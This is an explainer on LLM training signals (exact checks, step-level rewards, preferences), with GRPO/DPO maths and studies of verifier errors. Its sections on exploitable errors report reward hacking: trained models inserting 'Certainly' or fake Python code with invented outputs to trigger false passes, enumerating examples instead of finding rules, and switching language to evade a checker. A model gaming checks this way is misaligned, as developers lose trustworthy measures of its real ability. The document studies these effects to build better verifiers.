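# Choosing between exact outcome rewards, step-level feedback and human preferences when training language models

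## How a language model learns from a reward or a comparison

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually build one in stages. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer a request instead of continuing it. Next, the model trains on its own answers. It produces several, a check or a judge grades or compares them, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. This feedback can come from an exact check of the result, scores for each step of the work, or people's judgements of which answer is better.

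SFT comes first in most published recipes. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) on about 10,000 SFT examples, then on human comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and then with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. The book's figures for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, are about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts whose answers could be checked exactly. DeepSeek, however, trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026).

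### A maths tutor and three signals

Suppose a developer wants a maths tutor for school students. The tutor must reach the right answer, show valid steps, and explain them in a way that students find helpful. These requirements are the target, or what the developer wants from the model. Training requires a narrower signal that indicates which outputs to make more likely, and the developer has three to choose from.

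- An exact check compares the tutor's final answer with an answer key and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
- A process reward model (PRM), itself a trained model, scores each line of the tutor's working.
- Preference data record which of two explanations of the same problem a student or teacher liked better.

The first kind of reward is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, and the program that gives it is called a verifier. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, treats the reward the designer intends and the reward the verifier gives as two separate quantities. The two can differ for the tutor. If it makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right number, it earns 1, the same as for a sound derivation. The verifier has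 followed its rule correctly, but that rule checks only one of the target's three parts.

### From a reward to a changed model

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$, the policy gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training, or a whole sequence of actions if the model uses tools.

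Training then changes $\theta$ a little after each batch of rollouts. The RLHF Book reduces the family of methods to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make answer $y$ more probable. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the magnitude of $\Psi$ scales the size of the update.

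The simplest choice for $\Psi$ is the raw reward, but this works badly when rewards are 0 and 1. Wrong answers get a weight of zero, so the update never directly lowers their probability, and a right answer to a question the tutor always solves counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. If the baseline depends only on the prompt, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

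Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early work on human feedback, trains a second network to predict it, often one as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

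$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the tutor answers one algebra question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training pushes the probability of each right answer up more strongly than it pushes that of each wrong one down, but there are fewer right answers, so the eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

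GRPO with an outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, so a muddled third line in a right answer gets +1.73, while a good first line in a wrong answer gets −0.58. Over many rollouts, the good line should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so the updates should favor it on average, but this is a slow way to learn which line was at fault.

The formula also means that a question is useful for training only if the policy gets some of its answers right and some wrong. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the group, which takes as much computing as any other. This happens often. In a maths experiment at Meta, described in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement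 Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to skip roughly half the problems in each batch for this reason. This is also a practical reason to do SFT first, since a policy that never solves a problem can't learn from a check that only marks answers right or wrong.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable because it produces the most extreme individual weights in nearly unanimous groups. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. Gupta and Joshi list a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division, which would leave the tutor's answers at +0.75 and −0.25.

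Two restraints keep the updates from going too far. One is clipping, which GRPO takes over from PPO: once an update has moved a token's probability past a set margin in the direction that its advantage favours, the algorithm stops pushing. Clipping limits a single round of updates. The other restraint, the KL penalty, limits the total distance from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT. The policy then maximises

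$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

An answer that the policy now gives with twice its original probability counts as log 2, about 0.69, in the average, and an answer whose probability is unchanged counts as zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the tutor close to the way of explaining it learned from examples, while a small one lets it move further away to get a higher reward. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, with 64 answers per question.

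The penalty matters most where the reward is only an estimate of quality, because the policy can then earn reward in ways the developer never wanted. According to the RLHF Book, many recent recipes for training on exact checks omit the penalty. This removes one restraint on drift, so developers still have to monitor it. NVIDIA's *Choose an RL Alignment Step*, a guide for users of its training software, says that average reward alone is not enough and recommends tracking the KL distance, the variance of the reward, the length of answers and the results on held-out tasks.

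### From a comparison to a changed model

A teacher who prefers explanation A to explanation B has not given either one a score. Developers can train a language model on such preferences in two ways. They can fit a reward model, which learns from many comparisons to score single answers, and pass its scores to PPO or GRPO. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model.

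Learning from a reward is similar to learning from a comparison. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) extends an earlier framework so that SFT, GRPO and DPO all fit one policy-gradient form and differ in the weight they give each answer. SFT gives every example a weight of 1, while GRPO uses the advantage as the weight. DPO gives the preferred answer a positive weight and the rejected answer a negative weight of the same size. Both weights shrink toward zero as the policy learns to separate the two answers.

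DPO in its original, offline form uses pairs that were all collected before training begins. In the online form, the current policy writes new answers at every step, and a verifier or reward model sorts them into pairs.

### The signal and the algorithm are separate choices

NVIDIA's guide recommends choosing a method by how the reward enters training: DPO for a fixed set of preference pairs, RLVR with GRPO for deterministic checks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback when a reward model or judge supplies scores. This is a sensible default, but it encourages people to say "DPO" when they mean human preferences and "GRPO" when they mean exact checks, although the mathematics requires neither pairing. *DeepSeekMath* splits every training method into three parts: where the answers come from, what supplies the reward, and how the algorithm turns the reward into a weight. Its table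 lists a rule as the source of reward for DPO and a trained model for GRPO, the reverse of how people usually pair them today.

An answer key can supply pairs for DPO without a human judge. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several answers to each maths problem, ran them through an automatic checker, and randomly picked one correct answer as preferred and one incorrect answer as rejected. For open-ended chat, they scored the answers with a reward model. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. Similarly, a PRM can supply rewards during training or, without any training, rank a set of finished answers so that the tutor shows the student the best one.

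The same right-or-wrong check can be used to train a model in different ways. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the answers that pass and trains on them as if they were SFT examples. From the tutor's eight attempts, it would train on the two right ones and discard the other six, whereas GRPO would also make those six less likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) attributes the difference between the methods to these failed answers, because GRPO discourages patterns that occur with failure and rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not. According to the same analysis, the two methods move the policy in the same direction when given unlimited fresh samples and very small steps, so the difference comes from working with small groups.

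The Meta experiments show roughly how much each choice matters, because they varied the two separately on one starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | Signal | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Exact check on maths problems | 53.7 |
| Online DPO | Exact check on maths problems | 58.7 |
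| GRPO | Exact check on maths problems | 58.1 |
| Online DPO | Reward model on chat prompts | 35.0 |

With the same signal, online DPO and GRPO differ by 0.6 points, which is within the standard error. Training on fresh answers from the current policy scores about 5 points higher than training on answers collected in advance. Replacing the exact check with a chat reward model in online DPO lowers the maths score by almost 24 points, leaving the model worse than before any training, though its win rate on a chat benchmark nearly doubled, from 32.0% to 62.8%. That comparison also changed the prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to the signal alone. Still, a developer who trained the tutor only on what people like to read in general chat could end up with a pleasant tutor that gets more sums wrong.

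Other experiments that hold the signal fixed have produced conflicting results about which algorithm is better. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages, with identical rewards and training budgets, and 66.9% of calls were correct with GRPO, compared with 58.4% with PPO. *AgentArk* (2026) used the same PRM for both algorithms, and PPO scored higher in most settings, by less than one point. Each paper gives a plausible explanation for its result, but neither explanation would have predicted the other result.

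Model size can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in one code base, aiming to change only the loss function. DPO and a variant called SimPO learned from the same pairs of answers to school maths problems. SimPO trailed DPO by 10.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led by 2.0 at 7 billion. Some of that reversal came from formatting, because the larger SimPO model was unusually good at writing its answer in the form the strict scorer required. The study's wider ranking is harder to interpret because the methods learned from different information as well as with different losses. SFT used reference solutions, the DPO family used pairs that the model had generated itself, and the GRPO variant used rewards on new answers. The study is also a single-author preprint on one model family, and it has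 no GRPO result above 1.5 billion parameters.

Many published comparisons change both the training method and the source of the reward, so they can't show which one made the difference. *DeepSeekMath* credits GRPO's lead over an online form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning to GRPO's graded positive and negative weights. But GRPO used a trained reward model in that experiment while the other method used a right-or-wrong rule, which could also explain the lead. A cleaner comparison in the same paper uses GRPO throughout and finds that step rewards do better than outcome rewards. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a method built on a reward model, acknowledges this problem in its benchmark against DPO, which has no reward model to learn from. According to the paper, a fair test would compare the new method with PPO, using the same reward model, the same prompts and the same number of generated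 answers.

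## What makes a training signal good or bad

At least seven properties affect how good a training signal is, and a signal can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure, because training with two verifiers that are wrong equally often can produce a good maths tutor in one case and a useless one in the other.

| Property | What it measures | Example for the maths tutor |
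|---|---|---|
| Error rate | How often the signal is wrong | An answer key has misprints in 2% of its entries |
| Direction of error | Whether the signal accepts bad outputs or rejects good ones | A checker that expects "1/2" rejects "0.5" |
| Exploitability | Whether the policy can learn to produce the bad outputs that the signal accepts | A model judge passes any answer with a confident opening |
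| Coverage | How much of the target the signal measures | A final-answer check ignores the steps and the explanation |
| Density | How often the signal distinguishes one piece of work from another | One mark per answer, or one per line |
| Stability | Whether the error rates hold as the policy changes | A judge catches a weak tutor's slips but misses a strong tutor's |
| Price | Money, computing and labour for each verdict | Comparing two numbers is almost free, while a teacher needs minutes |

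Improving one property of a training signal often makes another worse. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite a maths verifier that combined a rule with a model, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%.

Coverage also determines what counts as an error. Suppose 50 of the tutor's 100 answers reach the right number, but 10 of those 50 use invalid steps. A perfect answer key accepts no bad answers if the target is only the right number. If the target also includes valid steps, 60 answers are bad and the key accepts 10 of them, or 17%.

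### False positives, false negatives and J

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that the signal accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good outputs that it rejects. One number combines them:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. A verifier with a $J$ of 0 accepts bad answers as often as good ones, and one with a negative $J$ accepts bad answers more often.

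Random errors multiply the training signal by $J$. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this from one assumption, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Let $r^*$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, and $\tilde r$ the reward that the real one gives. A right answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability FPR. A single line covers both cases:

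$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the baseline removes it and leaves the correct advantage multiplied by $J$.

Suppose the tutor's eight attempts, two of them right, are graded by a verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, so that $J$ is 0.7. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, and the average over all eight is 0.275. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.525 for right answers and −0.175 for wrong ones. Both are 0.7 times the values a perfect verifier would give, +0.75 and −0.25.

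GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers then becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For the tutor, noise raises $\sigma$ from 0.433 to 0.447, so the gap is 68% of its clean value instead of 70%.

$J$ is easy to miscalculate because the two rates have different denominators. Cai and colleagues report how a rule-based checker and a model judge marked Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 MATH-500 problems. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. As shares of all 500 answers, these errors are 10.4% and 0% for the checker, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the judge. Subtracting each verifier's two shares from 1 gives 0.896 for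 the checker and 0.502 for the judge, but these are their accuracies rather than $J$.

To find $J$, we need the number of right answers. The same paper reports an accuracy of 52.0% on MATH-500 for the untrained model, which would mean about 260 right answers and 240 wrong ones.

| Verifier | Accuracy | FNR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0.896 | 52/260 = 20% | 0/240 = 0% | 0.80 |
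| Model judge | 0.502 | 81/260 = 31% | 168/240 = 70% | −0.01 |

The number of right answers is an estimate. But whatever the split between right and wrong answers, the judge's error counts can't give a $J$ above 0.035, so the judge was about as informative on these answers as a coin toss.

### What happens in training as J falls

Rad and colleagues turn the result about $J$ into a prediction about the whole course of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, $p$ changes at the rate

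$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign and $J$, every factor on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers disappear over time, and noise only affects how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with no KL penalty. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured first-attempt accuracy on 594 other problems. The model's accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

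| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 also show that false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Random acceptances make the rewards vary more, and GRPO's division by $\sigma$ then shrinks the useful part of the signal. At the starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and about 0.7 for the one with only false positives. The same theory predicts that a verifier with no false negatives does better late in training, so the order might reverse in a longer run.

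The experiment gives weaker support to the paper's other claim, that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one, and nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Under the paper's own theory, the claim doesn't hold when there is a KL penalty. The policy's error rate then settles between its starting value and zero, and a lower $J$ leaves it closer to the starting value.

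Other experiments showed losses that slower learning doesn't explain. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, which gives a $J$ of 0.7, well above zero. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but stayed at 73.9% when the model was trained on clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that in El Mansouri and colleagues' *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs didn't use clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. A positive $J$ therefore means that the average update points in the right direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will stay stable.

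### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of $J$ assumed that every wrong answer has the same chance of being marked correct. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors of that kind random, and call an error systematic if it depends on the question or on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

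Suppose the tutor is right 20% of the time and a developer can choose between two verifiers. Both accept every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, so both have an accuracy of 92% and a $J$ of 0.9. Verifier A accepts wrong answers at random. Verifier B accepts any wrong answer that contains the word "clearly", which appears in 10% of them.

Under A, a tutor that is always wrong earns 0.1 on average and can earn more only by being right more often. Under B, a tutor that writes "clearly" in every answer earns 1 each time, right or wrong. B's FPR is then 100% and its $J$ is zero. The developer's measurement of 92% was correct for the tutor before training.

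Subtracting a baseline can cancel the false positive rate only if it is the same for every wrong answer. If some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others, they get a higher advantage, and training makes them more common.

Egashira and colleagues measured the effect on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the check and trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when the check had no added errors. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new sums.

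| Error added to the exact check | Qwen3-1.7B-Base (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
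| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rejecting answers in one format did little harm because the models soon stopped using it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo began writing in a way that the language detector misclassified.

The learnable false positives did far more damage. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound working, so nearly every rollout earned the full reward and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like code and followed it with an invented output. Training reinforced this instead of arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

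To predict which outcome a trigger will cause, the paper defines its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, under the perfect check, of the answers that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers with trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from the true rewards. A negative conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than average. The researchers then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers and found that the trigger's frequency before training also mattered. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model trained with that trigger ended up repeating its instructions, and its true reward was 0.02. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9%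 of answers. Training made that phrase rarer, and the true reward reached 0.89. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage (+0.27), and the true reward levelled off at 0.68.

These runs include a real version of the choice between A and B. At OLMo's starting accuracy, a trigger found in 12.8% of all answers can have appeared in at most about 15% of the wrong ones, so the verifier that accepted it started with a lower FPR than the one that randomly accepted 20% of wrong answers. Yet it produced by far the worse model, while random acceptance left OLMo at 89.7%. Another test gave a similar result. One check accepted near misses on both sides of the true value, and a narrower version accepted them on only one side. The narrower check started with a lower FPR, but the models did worse with it, especially OLMo, probably because it taught them to guess consistently too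 high or too low.

A trigger takes over only if it reliably earns the false reward. When "python" earned it only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was almost normal. At 80%, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed. Using the exact check at one step in ten also largely restored learning in the runs that had levelled off, while the "python" runs needed it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

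Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit vary in how much harm they do. In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training a model on incomplete program tests raised its training reward by 8.37 points but left its accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, according to Gupta and Joshi. Cai and colleagues got a worse result when they set the FNR at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with an FPR of 20% for all of them. $J$ was positive for every format, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

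### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 have seemingly contradictory titles, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang). Gupta and Joshi describe the experiments behind both and attribute most of the conflict to the different kinds of error the papers studied.

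Plesner and colleagues mostly flipped rewards at random. When they flipped whole groups of rollouts together, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run at flip rates of up to 15%. In an earlier paper, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues found that training tolerated even more noise. They reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. $J$ is +1 on 60% of those questions and −1 on the other 40%, for an average of 0.2. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes the average zero, the model learned nothing.

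This tolerance probably arises because correct methods carry over from one question to another, whereas the wrong answers rewarded on the flipped questions have little in common. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though $J$ was 0.4.

Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in the answer key with wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi say these came from the model's own mistakes, while Egashira and colleagues say they came from another model. Suppose that the tutor often adds 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5. If the faulty key has a random fraction as the answer, no attempt matches it and the tutor learns nothing from the question. If the key has 2/5, training rewards the tutor's usual mistake instead of the right answer. Replacing 10% of the key in this way lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of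 it lowered the score by 9.8.

The difference also affects which remedies work. If a developer knows both error rates, the corrected reward $(\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR})/J$ equals the true reward on average. Cai and colleagues tested this correction and a second one that needs only the FNR, applying both after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them out. With their format-dependent noise, the corrections raised average accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively. On Zhu and Kang's labels, the second correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answer key helped.

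The kind of error explains only part of the contrast, which the titles also exaggerate. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of individual rewards, instead of whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That is more than Zhu and Kang lost by corrupting 10% of their key, although the tasks and models differed. When Plesner and colleagues used a real model with 4 billion parameters as the verifier, training levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a verifier with 30 billion. So an imperfect verifier can be good enough if its errors are close to random and the developer can accept losing a few points, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee either condition.

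### Signals that barely separate the policy's answers

A signal can make no mistakes at all and still teach slowly. For a single prompt, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward on that prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by the typical size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. If the policy's answers all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however accurately the signal ranks them.

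One reward model for the tutor could give every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.50, so that it never ranks a pair wrongly. Another could give right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, but swap the two scores for one answer in ten, at random. On average, the second model scores right answers 0.64 higher than wrong ones, which is 32 times the first model's gap of 0.02. An algorithm that uses raw scores therefore gets a correspondingly stronger training signal from the second model, even though that model is less accurate.

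With a KL penalty, a small reward gap limits the policy's final accuracy instead of only delaying it. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the gap in reward between right and wrong answers and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With a gap of 0.02 and a $\beta$ of 0.04, a tutor that starts at 25% correct can reach only about 35%, however long it trains. With the second reward model, the limit is practically 100%.

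GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, because a gap of 0.02 and a gap of 0.8 lead to the same advantages. But it also magnifies meaningless differences. If all eight answers are right and their scores differ by 0.01 because of the wording, GRPO trains on the wording as strongly as it would on a difference in correctness.

When a reward only marks answers right or wrong, its variance depends only on the model's success rate, $p$, and is largest when $p$ is 50%. Rad and colleagues find that, with an error-free verifier, the speed of learning is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. The model therefore learns about 4.6 times as fast from a question it gets right half the time as from one it gets right 10% of the time, and about 127 times as fast as from one it gets right 1% of the time.

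A training signal's variance and error rates both depend on the current policy. A reward model that clearly separates a beginner's answers may give a better tutor's answers almost equal scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier, working without an answer key, that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. No model was being trained on that verifier, so the result is indirect evidence about training, but it is a good reason to measure FPR and FNR again on the policy's own answers at the end of a run.

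### How narrow the evidence is

Gupta and Joshi found 46 studies that trained a policy with an imperfect verifier, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main tests on OLMo3-32B and saw the same pattern, but these tests also used only arithmetic problems.

The reliance on Qwen matters because these models sometimes improve when, according to the theory, they shouldn't. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, versus 29.1 with correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Cai and colleagues' training results fit this pattern. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

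| Model | Before training (%) | Rule checker (%) | Model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |

All three models built on Qwen improved and only the Llama model got worse, even though they should have learned nothing from the judge if it was as uninformative in training as the one on MATH-500. A developer who had tested the judge only on Qwen models would have concluded that it worked.

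Researchers disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen's scores. One explanation is that clipping strengthens behaviours Qwen already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the benchmark was in the model's pre-training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that any sufficiently strong model can gain from random rewards, since some models outside the Qwen family have done so. Until this is settled, a gain by a Qwen maths model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the training signal was good.

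## Rewards from an exact check of the result

Most exact rewards come from three kinds of program. An answer checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, a test suite runs code the model wrote, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. All three take little compute to run. For *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) collected 307,420 verdicts from answer checkers without using graphics processors (GPUs). But passing a check doesn't guarantee everything most developers want from a model.

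| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the key's, under the checker's rules | Whether the steps are valid and the explanation helps | Problems with one short answer |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs, and whether the code is safe and readable | Software whose behaviour developers can pin down with examples |
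| Proof checking | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem | Theorems, and programs with a formal specification |

### Answer matching

An answer checker finds the final answer in the model's text, often inside a box specified in the prompt. It then converts the answer to a standard form and compares it with the answer key, as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression.

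An exact check of the result does not cover the working. A tutor could simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and earn the full reward, because 1/4 is correct, even though the method fails on almost every other fraction. Training can reinforce shortcuts like this. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to find a general rule that sorts examples into groups. The checker tested only the resulting groups, and the trained models learned to list the examples one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter check, which also tested the rule on an equivalent version of the puzzle, kept the gap between reward and true performance near zero.

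When only the final answer is checked, checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. On maths, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers (their recall). Recall falls to between 35% and 58% on general science questions. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed from the answer key only in language, format or notation.

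Much of this is due to settings. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was certainly an error.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted (%) | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8 | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX formulas | 79.9 | Whitespace and punctuation |
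| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3 | Answers it failed to parse |
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2 | Whitespace and punctuation |

Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, and whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in its default setting. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for the same answers. The percentages aren't error rates for training, because real models don't produce these rewrites at the same rates.

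The cascade also had an unexpected false positive. It tolerated a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more, such as a tutor's answer of 10,001 instead of 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the true value was smaller.

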